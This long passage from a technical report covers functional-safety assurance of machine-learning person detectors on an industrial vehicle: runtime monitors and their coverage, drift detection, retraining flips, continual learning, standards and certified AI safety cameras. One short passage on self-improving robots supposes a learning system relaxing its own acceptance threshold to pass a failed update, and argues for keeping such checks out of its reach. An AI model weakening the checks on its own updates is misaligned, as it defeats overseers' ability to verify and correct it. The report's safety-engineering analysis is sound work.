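Engineers can also write down how a correct output should behave over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME, a system that turns such rules into monitoring software. One of their examples is

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1] (confidence > 0.8))

G means "at all times" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". The rule requires that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence exceeds 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A program generates the monitor from the rule. The monitor takes in sensor data and the detector's labels, confidence scores and object positions, and its main output is whether the detector has violated the rule. In the test, the monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time.

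Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator, using a rule that required the detector to recognise a nearby pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and FAME flagged 29 of these failures (93.5 per cent). In one of them, the detector had already found a pedestrian but lost them for 12 images when the sun dazzled the camera. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

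Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could be as low as 79 per cent and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. The false-alarm figure also comes only from runs with clear visibility.

In both failures that FAME missed, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but during operation the monitor would need another source of information to establish that the object is a pedestrian. The hall vehicle has the same problem when someone steps out from behind a rack and the model never recognises them. A rule about vanishing people does not apply there because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

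### How many misses a monitor must catch

A monitor does for a trained model what a built-in check does for a contactor, so engineers can describe its performance as diagnostic coverage. If the model misses a share p of people and the monitor catches a share c of those misses in time, the remaining miss rate is

p(1 − c)

Suppose the hall vehicle's model misses one person in 10,000. The monitor must then catch 99.9 per cent of those misses to reach the target miss rate of 10⁻⁷. Coverage of 99 per cent, which ISO 13849-1 already classes as high, would leave a miss rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. If the 93.5 per cent from the FAME simulation applied here, the miss rate would be 65 times the target.

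Confident errors make 99.9 per cent coverage hard to reach. When the model misses a person in dust, its confidence may be low or the image unusually bright, and a monitor can detect either. But a worker in a fire-protection suit may appear in an ordinary image, and the model may report with high confidence that nobody is there. If one in 200 misses is of this kind and the monitor detects none of them, its coverage cannot exceed 99.5 per cent. A monitor trained on the same pictures as the model is likely to share some of its weaknesses, as two similar detection channels do.

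Demonstrating such coverage is as difficult as testing the vehicle directly. To show 99.9 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor must catch about 3,000 misses in a row. The model misses one person in 10,000, so collecting that many misses takes about 30 million demands, the same number needed to test the model and monitor together. Testers can provoke misses with artificial fog or noise, but coverage in the runway experiment ranged from 6 to 100 per cent depending on the monitor and the disturbance, so coverage of artificial misses is weak evidence of coverage of natural ones.

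A monitor's coverage also depends on the model. Suppose the model's miss rate is 10⁻⁴. Of these misses, 90 per cent occur in dust, where the monitor catches all of them, and 10 per cent involve fire-protection suits, where it catches none. The rate of uncaught misses is then 10⁻⁵. If developers retrain the model so that it no longer misses anyone in dust, its own miss rate falls to 10⁻⁵, but the monitor's coverage falls from 90 per cent to zero and the rate of uncaught misses stays the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot measure coverage once and reuse the figure for every later version.

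### Slow changes and missing records

Some changes affect the vehicle itself. Possenti and colleagues describe how salt and humidity corrode a camera's seals, and how dust on the image sensor leaves permanent dark spots. In road tests reported in *VALISENS* (2025), a detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a lens partly covered by a leaf. In an accelerated ageing test with repeated heating and cooling, the cameras showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness, but the test did not involve years of dust and cleaning.

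Camera faults are relatively easy to find because engineers know what a good image looks like. The vehicle could photograph a printed test figure at its charging station every day and not start if the contrast is too low. Developers can set the contrast limit in advance by adding artificial dirt to recorded images. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds such dirt at three levels of severity.

Changes in the surroundings are harder to judge. Drift detection compares recent data with older data. According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), methods that compare only the inputs need no labels but also react to harmless changes, while methods that measure errors directly need labels. Repainting the hall floor, for example, changes every image but may not affect safety. Two new fire-protection suits hardly change the average image, but the model may fail to detect the people wearing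 them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that common measures of drift correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

Newer methods are designed to flag only harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between plausible versions of a model as a warning sign, though its guarantees depend on assumptions and its detection rates vary between runs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) repeatedly tests whether average performance has fallen too far, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. This guarantee limits needless investigations, but the test may still be slow to detect a rare error.

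Even with perfect records, the manufacturer of the hall vehicle would be slow to detect a rise in the miss rate. A fleet of 100 vehicles running non-stop faces about 8.8 million demands a year. At a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ per demand, it misses about one person a year. If new clothing raises the rate tenfold and the manufacturer investigates after the third miss in a year, that miss comes after about four months on average. If the rate had not changed, the manufacturer would investigate needlessly in about 6 per cent of years.

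However, most misses go unrecorded, because a vehicle that fails to detect a person has no detection to log. If staff or other sensors report only one miss in ten, collecting three reports takes more than three years. A laser scanner can uncover unreported misses, as in testing. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting such field data in shadow mode or behind a safety layer.

Late detections can give an earlier warning than misses. Suppose the model normally first detects people at an average distance of five metres, with a standard deviation of 80 centimetres. After 400 independent encounters, or 40 vehicle-hours, the average is precise enough to reveal a drop of 20 centimetres. This average could serve as a safety performance indicator, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes as a measurement that shows whether a claim in a safety argument still holds. But the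 average includes only people whom the model eventually detects, so the manufacturer also needs to stage encounters with new clothing, postures and racks.

### Why a better version can add a dangerous error

If monitoring reveals a weakness, developers may want to retrain the model, but retraining can also change its answers to images unrelated to that weakness. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The paper compares two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3 per cent of images, but they gave different answers on 10.4 per cent. Even replacing an early network with a much more accurate one caused negative flips on about 3 per cent of images.

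Developers can reduce these flips by penalising the new model when its outputs differ from the old model's, especially where the old model was right. In one experiment, this lowered the flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the overall error rate stayed at about 30 per cent. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips are most likely when developers add new categories. Teaching the hall vehicle to recognise forklifts could therefore make it worse at recognising people.

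An average can hide such a flip. Suppose the old version misses ten people in 100 million demands, spread over many situations. The new version misses four, all of them kneeling, and only 1,000 of the demands involve a kneeling person. The overall miss rate has fallen by 60 per cent, but the new version misses the person in one of every 250 demands that involve kneeling.

Correct repairs to conventional code can have similar effects. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes software that looks for unusual events in recordings from flights. Its developers corrected an error in its speed measurement that had made parked vehicles appear to be moving. The program had been using those vehicles to learn what normal traffic looks like. After the correction, it had 33 observations to learn from instead of 228, too few to report a car it had previously detected.

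To find negative flips, developers can run both versions on the same recorded encounters. They only need to review cases in which the old version reports a person and the new one does not. If the old version misses a share p of people, and the new one misses a share f that the old one detected, the new miss rate satisfies

p_new ≤ p + f

If tests have shown that p is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, the new version meets the target when f is also within that limit, so evidence about the old version can still be used. The comparison saves labelling and may save new driving, but showing that f is this small still takes about 60 million recorded encounters without a flip.

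### Keeping the model frozen

The simplest policy is to leave the model unchanged. The manufacturer then has to establish that everything else the evidence depends on has stayed the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate a claim without any obvious failure, including new firmware, a replaced or recalibrated sensor, a different load or workspace, and new users. A newer type of camera could make the old tests irrelevant even though the model's parameters are identical.

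Freezing the model lets evidence accumulate for a single version, but its known weaknesses remain. If the model misses people in fire-protection suits, the manufacturer can exclude fire drills from the operating conditions and require the hall's operator to stop the vehicles during them. This is often quicker than proving a new model safe, but it depends on the operator following the rule.

### Releasing reassessed versions

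Another policy is to retrain the model away from the machine and release a new frozen version after reassessment. The reassessment must show that the complete function still meets its reliability target and that the new model makes no dangerous new errors. It must also cover how well the monitor works with the new model and the number of demands on the safety layer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, a way to return to the old version, and alert thresholds during use. After a return to the old version, its evidence is valid only if the hall has not changed in the meantime.

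*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines how safe driving before a change can support confidence afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to new surroundings, such as a change from winter to summer. Its key assumption, that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, reduces the amount of new evidence needed.

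For the hall vehicle, suppose an assessor is certain that the old version misses no more than one person in 100 million, and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs 8.3 million demands without a miss, as in the earlier conservative calculation. This shorter test depends on two strong beliefs. Showing that the old version was that good would have taken about 300 million demands without a miss, even for 95 per cent confidence rather than certainty. Because negative flips occur, higher average accuracy alone cannot justify 90 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse.

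### Learning in use with a check after each step

If a vehicle's person detector kept learning after release, it could adapt to people's new coats within days, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 rules out continued learning for safety functions. Mattiuzzo and colleagues want a check after each optimisation step. For a person detector, that check would have to cover the miss rate, which a verifier cannot prove.

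Repeated statistical tests become impractical because every nightly test is another chance for an inadequate version to pass by luck. To keep the chance of this at 5 per cent over a year, each test needs about 89 million demands without a miss. At eight images per demand and 100 images a second, testing each night's update would take 82 days of computing. If every vehicle learned separately, a manufacturer could also no longer pool evidence from its fleet.

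A strict check may also reject useful updates. *SGM* (2025) describes a statistical gate for systems that modify themselves. In one comparison, a change improved image classification by an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs, but the gate could not certify it because the lower limit on the true improvement was about minus 80 points.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid testing each update separately. Before learning continues, the method calculates a range for every parameter. Any model within those ranges keeps a required average performance on the original task. If an update would take the parameters outside the ranges, the method moves them back to the edge. The calculation resembles interval bound propagation, except that the parameters vary instead of the inputs. The guarantee covers every later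 update within the certified ranges, whatever data the machine learns from.

The researchers demonstrated this on a small network for handwritten digits and on the final layer of a larger image network. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, so the early layers may have almost no room to change. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on the old task, so it allows negative flips and does not cover the new coats. With the paper's general statistical bound, showing an error rate of 10⁻⁷ would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, even if the certified region produced no errors. A bound designed for error-free tests would reduce this to the familiar 30 million.

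The learning system must not be able to weaken its own check. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes robots whose coding agents can use safety and verification services but cannot modify them, and recommends extending this separation to any program that revises the learning procedure. On the hall vehicle, the permitted region, the test recordings and the acceptance threshold would have to be in protected memory that only the manufacturer can change. Otherwise the system could relax the threshold and pass an update that had failed the check.

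## Assessing a trained model: standards and safety arguments

Test results, proofs and monitoring records each cover part of a trained model's behaviour, and an assessor must judge whether together they justify releasing it. For conventional safety software, IEC 61508 provides the criteria in tables of techniques, such as code reviews and coverage tests, with stricter recommendations at higher SILs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, goes through these tables and notes which techniques still apply to AI.

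### Why a software review does not transfer

A trained model has no written specification for a reviewer to check it against. TR 5469 explains that the choice of training data takes the place of that specification. If the hall vehicle must stop for wheelchair users, the developers might add 2,000 pictures of wheelchair users to the training data. Training then changes parameters throughout the network, so the reviewer cannot point to the part that fulfils the requirement.

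Developers cannot check each safeguard in a trained model by itself, because one may affect another. For example, training the model on pictures of wheelchair users may also change how well it detects people who are crouching. In conventional software, engineers usually design measures against different risks so that they do not interfere with each other.

Full test coverage of a neural network's code also shows almost nothing about whether the detector finds people. IEC 61508 lists tests that run every statement and branch of a program, because an untested branch may contain a wrong decision. But a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single picture can run all its code.

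Reviewers can still use many techniques on the software around the model, such as coding standards and static analysis for the libraries that run the network. They can also use fault trees and black-box tests on the whole system. TR 5469 describes coding rules as very difficult to apply to the model itself, and suggests replacing limits on lines of code with limits on neurons, connections or layers. It also points to standards for protective sensors, which divide person detection into measurable functions. For example, a certain number of pixels may have to return a value within a stated tolerance.

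Much of the review therefore focuses on the data. Assessors have to check that the test data include every dangerous situation from the risk assessment, cover reasonable variations of each, and contain enough examples. They also have to check that the model's answers remain stable under small variations. TR 5469 describes stricter data coverage for stricter safety requirements. At the lowest level, developers need some examples of each attribute linked to a major risk. At the middle level, the data should in principle contain every pair of relevant attributes. At the highest level, developers set and justify their own standard, such as including every combination of three relevant attributes.

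If the hall vehicle's developers distinguish five kinds each of clothing, posture, lighting, distance, direction of approach and background, there are 15,625 combinations. With careful selection, 25 combinations are enough to include every pair of these features, and 125 are enough to include every group of three. A set that covers only pairs may therefore lack a kneeling person in a fire-protection suit in dim light. Checking which combinations the data covers takes little effort and can expose gaps, but it does not measure how often the model fails.

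### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI by how well engineers can assess it and by how it is used. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. This class includes simple models whose parameters an engineer has set by hand or can check after training, such as the decision tree in the die-casting plant. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, they know of no adequate methods.

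One system can contain components of different classes. The library that multiplies the numbers in a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III. The class depends on the state of knowledge, as the third condition of 2021 does, so a network could move from Class III to Class II as methods improve.

The table shows the usage levels with possible examples from the factory hall.

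| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make its decisions automatically | Camera model that decides when to brake for a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, cannot make its decisions automatically | Model that checks the cameras for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that generates the braking program |
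| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Tool that helps to develop a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Route planner that changes the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | Battery forecast on a separate computer |

TR 5469 presents an example scheme in which existing standards are sufficient for Class I technology at every level, and for all classes at level D. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements, which developers have to work out for the particular use. For Class III at those levels, TR 5469 states that no adequate set of methods was known when it was published, but it does not formally prohibit such uses. A model may keep learning in operation only at level D.

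The hall vehicle's person detector is at level A1, because it decides automatically whether the vehicle brakes. Its class is harder to determine. TR 5469 describes a similar warehouse vehicle, on which a neural network turns camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software then checks whether anything is too close and triggers a protective stop. TR 5469 puts this network at level A1 and in Class II, on the grounds that methods are available for properties such as robustness and verifiability.

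That network's task is easier to specify, because an instrument can measure the true distance to an object, whereas a label has to establish whether the object is a person. The example also lists kinds of evidence, such as error measures for pixels, images and sequences, but gives no thresholds. An assessor who only requires that suitable methods exist would put the hall vehicle's detector in Class II as well. Another might require that those methods can demonstrate a rate of one miss in ten million demands, and put the detector in Class III until someone has used them to do so.

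### IEC 61508 and the successor to TR 5469

Experts disagree about how far IEC 61508 discourages the use of AI. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard's 2010 edition does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software less predictable, harder to understand and harder to test. The paper finds the machinery standard IEC 62061 equally strict. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports an interpretation of IEC 61508 that advises against AI even for diagnostics.

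However, this reading relies on a table row titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", in a list of design techniques that includes fault detection and error-detecting codes. On a narrow reading, the row covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, not a model that detects people. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since developers may use such a technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. Neither reading gives the hall vehicle's manufacturer a method for assessing the detector.

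According to TR 5469, this row is under review for future editions. Klüver and colleagues, who include employees of a sensor manufacturer and the testing organisation TÜV Nord, expect the next edition to permit AI or at least give hints on suitable rules. Manufacturers cannot rely on such a change until that edition is published.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, describes requirements for three cases: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Manufacturers will have to use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series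 together, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2.

Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period on its committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies vote on, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin) still found no finished standard for AI in safety-critical systems. The completed series will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

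### Building a safety argument with AMLAS

Without a finished standard, developers can present their evidence as an assurance case. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides them through building one for a machine-learning component in six stages. At the end of each stage, they fill in a standard argument pattern with the evidence they have collected. The table shows the stages for the hall vehicle, based on the overview in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025).

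| Stage | Work on the person detector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the hall, the vehicle and the detector's role | Safety requirements allocated to the detector |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into measurable terms, such as one miss in 20 million demands and detection at least 2.88 metres away | Requirements for the model |
| 3. Data management | Decide which people, postures and lighting the pictures must include | Data requirements, a report justifying them, and data sets |
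| 4. Model learning | Train the model and compare versions | Development log, trained model and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Test the chosen version against the requirements | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and run the complete vehicle through realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

AMLAS has four criteria for the third stage. Relevance means, for example, that the training pictures come from the same type of camera as the one on the vehicle. Accuracy concerns the labels, balance concerns the proportions of different cases, and completeness concerns the coverage of the operating conditions. If the model then misses too many people in dim light during the verification tests, the developers return to the third stage and collect more pictures.

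AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole machine are correct, and leaves the evidence for them to the machine's overall safety case. Its six stages therefore cannot correct errors in those requirements. If the requirements are based on people stepping in front of the vehicle ten times an hour, but it happens fifty times an hour, the developers can complete every stage carefully and still aim for a miss rate five times too high.

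The requirements must also concern harm. Khlaaf warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. In Khlaaf's example, getting into the correct lane before a turn is part of a driverless car's intended function, but protecting people takes a further requirement that the car not force other road users to brake or swerve sharply.

### Arguments for models that learn by trial and error

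AMLAS was designed for models trained on labelled examples. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning. A controller trained this way chooses a sequence of actions, and an action that looks harmless by itself can lead to a collision several steps later. Developers therefore have to assess whole sequences, and their requirements for the model overlap with those for the entire machine.

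The third stage changes most. It produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of fixed sets of labelled data. An independent team writes the verification plan. If the controller learns in a simulator, the four data criteria apply to the simulator. It must reproduce real movements accurately, cover the operating conditions and produce sensor readings that resemble those on the real machine. The training plan must make the controller explore enough different situations.

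The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination without running out of energy, spending too long in unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. According to a hazard analysis, about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could damage its cargo. The vehicle must reach its destination on at least 60 per cent of missions.

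The requirement that the vehicle will not collide "on any mission with probability of 0.1" is ambiguous. It presumably means at most one collision in ten missions, but someone could read it as allowing nine. The later stages would test the controller against whichever reading the team adopted, so an assessor has to examine the requirement itself. Even the stricter reading would be far too lenient for a vehicle among people. The example therefore shows how to organise an argument, but not that reinforcement learning can reach a level such as PL d.

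### What assessors see for cars and aircraft

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, makes the assurance argument a central product of development. Separate clauses cover deriving safety requirements, designing and checking data sets, testing the AI system, analysing its possible errors and keeping it safe in use. Each clause ends by listing the documents that developers must produce. The assurance argument combines numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and the manufacturer has to re-evaluate it periodically after release. After retraining, the system is validated and approved again.

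*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies the specification to a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside its permitted area. Developers begin with the safety argument, then derive the AI's safety requirements from the car's safety requirements, the range of possible inputs, the hazard analysis and weaknesses found during operation. Evidence from the road can therefore lead to new requirements as well as a better model.

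ISO is working on a successor to the specification. Two proposals from February 2026 would divide it into parts, the first on definitions and concepts and the second on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

EASA gives applicants a more detailed list of objectives. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "learning assurance", which supplements the usual development process for aircraft software with steps for data and training. Applicants define the operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative. They verify the trained model, then verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because conversion can change its outputs. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a formal consultation document, NPA 2025-07.

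One objective in the concept paper is a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used in development. An aviation assessor can therefore check a specific figure, whereas an assessor using ISO/PAS 8800 has more freedom to decide how to combine numbers and reasoning. But such a bound, like the one that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for model updates, can be far too loose for a demanding target. The hall vehicle would still need an enormous test or an independent safeguard under either the concept paper or ISO/PAS 8800.

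### Does a good process show a low failure rate?

Critics of process evidence object that developers can follow every step and still produce an unreliable model. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* argues that either the training data must be classified without errors or developers must be able to calculate the error probability well.

Suppose the hall vehicle's developers complete all the AMLAS stages and the verification team observes 100,000 independent encounters without a miss. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows that the detector misses at most about one person in 33,000. The PL d limit is 300 times stricter. In their safety argument, the developers can explain why they expect the detector to do better than the test shows, but nothing in the AMLAS process measures how much better.

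Supporters reply that assessors have always accepted conventional software on this basis, without a measured failure rate. TR 5469 likewise recommends judging an AI system indirectly, by analysing how developers built it.

The precedent is convincing for independent labelling, separate test data and strict version control, which prevent known kinds of mistake, just as code reviews do. It is less convincing for a miss rate, because developers release a trained model knowing that some errors remain. Besides process measures, TR 5469 recommends testing the detection of people on a large database, sized to suit the target failure rate and the required confidence.

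Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the two. For the hall vehicle, process evidence could justify the assessor's confidence before the test that the developers have reached their goal of one miss in 100 million demands. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident of this still needs 8.3 million demands without a miss, but one who is 95 per cent confident needs none. Two assessors who read the same documents and differ by five percentage points could therefore disagree about whether 830,000 hours of testing are needed.

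### How consistently assessors judge

Little direct evidence exists on how often assessors reach the same verdict on the same safety argument, but published classifications show that they could disagree. Flehmig and colleagues developed an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leakage rate and another forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. An independent, conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves if the gas reaches a dangerous concentration.

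The paper assigns the AI to usage level D because the shutdown does not depend on it. But the AI is meant to let operators intervene before the shutdown has to act, which reduces the demand rate. TR 5469 gives AI that increases or decreases the demand rate as an example of level C. A wrong forecast could also increase the demand rate by reassuring operators and making them wait. The choice of level matters because the models may keep learning in operation under level D but not under level C.

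Klüver and colleagues use a program to try to make such judgements repeatable. For each SIL, experts specify how fully a system must meet each requirement on a long list, with requirements on subjects such as testing, data quality, redundancy and explanation. A developer then enters how fully a new system meets each requirement, and the program finds the SIL whose specified levels are most similar. It measures similarity in two ways and treats the result as inconclusive if the two give different results.

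The program always produces the same result from the same entries, and an assessor can trace that result. However, the experts based the profiles on the literature, their own experience and their discussions, so another group might have chosen different profiles. Developers could also disagree about whether their data quality deserves a high or moderate score.

Assessors can agree and still be wrong. *The Nimrod Review* (Charles Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer prepared the safety case, an independent adviser supported it and the Ministry of Defence accepted it, but it missed the danger that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. This was a single case and did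 not involve AI, but an assessor could make the same mistake about a vehicle with a long record of apparently safe operation.

### Explanations as evidence

If engineers could fully understand how a trained model reaches its decisions, they could assess it much like conventional software, and it could count as Class I under TR 5469. Engineers can sometimes extract a rule from a model and write it as an ordinary program, which they can review line by line. This is more practical for a model with a few measured inputs than for one that recognises people in images.

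For image models, developers often use heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an answer. Suppose a heat map shows that the hall vehicle's detector responds to orange vests and hardly at all to the people wearing them. The developers have found a serious weakness, even if the detector passed every test in which people wore vests. They can retrain it with added pictures of people in other clothes and test the new version specifically on such cases.

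A heat map that highlights the whole person is much weaker evidence in the detector's favour. It explains the detector's output for only one image, and the detector may respond to something else in the next. TR 5469 cautions that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify a claim of safety, because other layers may change the result. Klüver and colleagues similarly consider explanations insufficient without evidence of robustness, reliability and data quality.

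Some heat maps do not depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random values, and several explanation methods still produced maps similar to the originals. An assessor could find such a map convincing because it traces a person's outline, although it would look much the same for a network that cannot recognise anyone.

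In a later study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to judge image classifiers, some of which had deliberate defects. The participants relied mainly on the classifiers' answers and failed to identify the defective ones from the heat maps. They were not professional safety assessors, who might do better with training and more time, but the result gives assessors no reason to accept a plausible heat map in place of test encounters.

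## What certified and deployed systems show

Manufacturers already sell cameras that use machine learning to detect people around construction machines and robot cells, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. The public evidence on the cameras consists mainly of certificates and test rules. The taxis' crash records are large enough to compare with those of human drivers.

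### Cameras that warn the driver

An excavator driver cannot see everyone who walks behind the machine, so a person detection camera warns the driver when somebody enters a set area around it. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) describes how the German accident insurers test such cameras. The current edition, GS-BAU-71, took effect in February 2026 and builds on GS-BAU-70, the rules for assistance systems.

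During the test, the machine stands still on flat ground. A tester covers the camera, a person takes up a position, and the tester uncovers the camera. The person takes up at least 20 positions in the open and at least 10 where a pillar or board hides about a third of the body. The person appears in each position once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without them, and kneels in some positions. The camera has to detect the person and trigger a warning every time. It must also ignore a cylinder about 90 centimetres high in at least 10 places, even when the cylinder is the colour of a high-visibility vest.

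Covering every required posture and outfit takes roughly 150 trials with a person. If the trials were independent, a perfect result would show only that the camera misses no more than about 2 per cent of people, at 95 per cent confidence. A camera that misses 1 per cent would pass more than one time in five. The hall vehicle has ten demands an hour, so a 2 per cent miss rate would mean one missed person every five hours. The 20 trials with the cylinder are also too few to rule out false warnings for one such object in eight.

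The test conditions are also favourable, as they exclude heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke, and the test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall and never lies on the ground. Detection may take at most 300 milliseconds, but testers can take the detection time from the manufacturer's documents.

These rules make the system somewhat easier to assess, because another test body could repeat the procedure and expect a similar verdict. They also require the manufacturer to state the system's operating limits, which anyone assessing the whole machine needs to know. They do not set a PL or SIL, and passing the test is not evidence that a camera could meet one. The camera only has to warn the driver, who must still notice the warning and brake in time.

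Updates are a weak point. If a manufacturer modifies parts of a tested product, DGUV Test examines only the differences. This works for a new bracket or loudspeaker, but after the AI model is retrained, a tester would have to repeat all the detection trials. The rules do at least require the active software version to be identifiable.

The German camera maker LUIS reports that its EDGE AI camera passed under GS-BAU-70 and GS-BAU-71 in March 2025, which must have been under an earlier edition of the rules. The certificate covers the complete camera, including its trained detection, as an assistance system. A manufacturer who connects such a camera to the brakes and relies on it to reduce risk is using it for a different purpose. The manual for Blaxtair, another AI camera that detects pedestrians, advises users to ask the vehicle's manufacturer before connecting it to the brakes.

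In *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons*, Tihay, Lamy and colleagues at INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, list what has to be known about any device that warns of collisions or avoids them, including when it fails to detect someone, how reliable its components are, which tests confirm its performance and what upkeep it needs. They also say that manufacturers should name the risks a device does not cover, such as a laser scanner that may miss a person dressed in black. Conventional sensors therefore have performance shortfalls too, but engineers can link the laser scanner's weakness to a measurable physical quantity, the light that the clothing reflects. Nobody has a comparable quantity for how hard a person is for a trained model to recognise.

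### A camera sensor certified to SIL 1

At least one manufacturer uses AI for more than assistance. The Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor NeuraSafe had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called it the first such camera in the world. NeuraSafe detects people near presses, crushers and robots, and can stop a machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator. According to Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, TÜV issued the certificate, and the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one. The weekly presents the sensor as a replacement for physical barriers.

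Invanta does not say in its announcement whether the certificate covers the trained model. It could cover the hardware and the checks that detect a broken camera, or how the developers wrote and tested the software. Either would be useful, but neither would show how often the model overlooks a person in full view of a working camera.

If the SIL did cover those misses, SIL 1 would allow one miss in a million demands at ten demands an hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million demands, or 300,000 hours, without a miss. Sensors already in use could accumulate that many hours. Technický týdeník reports that Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier model, NeuraSmart, and 70 sensors running non-stop for a year would accumulate about 610,000 hours. But somebody would have had to record every miss, and NeuraSmart is not the certified product but one that Invanta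 sells as a complementary system.

The certificate therefore suggests that an assessor found an acceptable way to judge at least part of an AI safety sensor. It does not establish that the model itself meets a reliability target. The person detection on the hall vehicle needs PL d, so SIL 1 would also be too low for it. The company says it is working on higher levels.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers another type of sensor, a three-dimensional ultrasonic one from the Norwegian company Sonair. It gives the sensor PL d and rates its systematic and random capability separately. Good ratings for both would still not show a trained model's miss rate.

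A TÜV certificate for a safety radar from Leuze comes closer to what an AI camera would need. It lists a PFH of 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ for the main safety functions, the diagnostic coverage and the share of failures with a common cause. That PFH is low enough for PL e, but the radar is certified only to PL d because a PL depends on more than the PFH. The certificate also states performance class D under TS 62998-1, a specification that sets limits for detection errors as well as breakdowns. These ratings are valid only if the user follows the instructions on where and how to install the radar, so the reliability figures apply only within the assessed limits. A certificate for a trained detector could use the same format, with a performance class for the model and the evidence behind it.

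### What testing organisations offer

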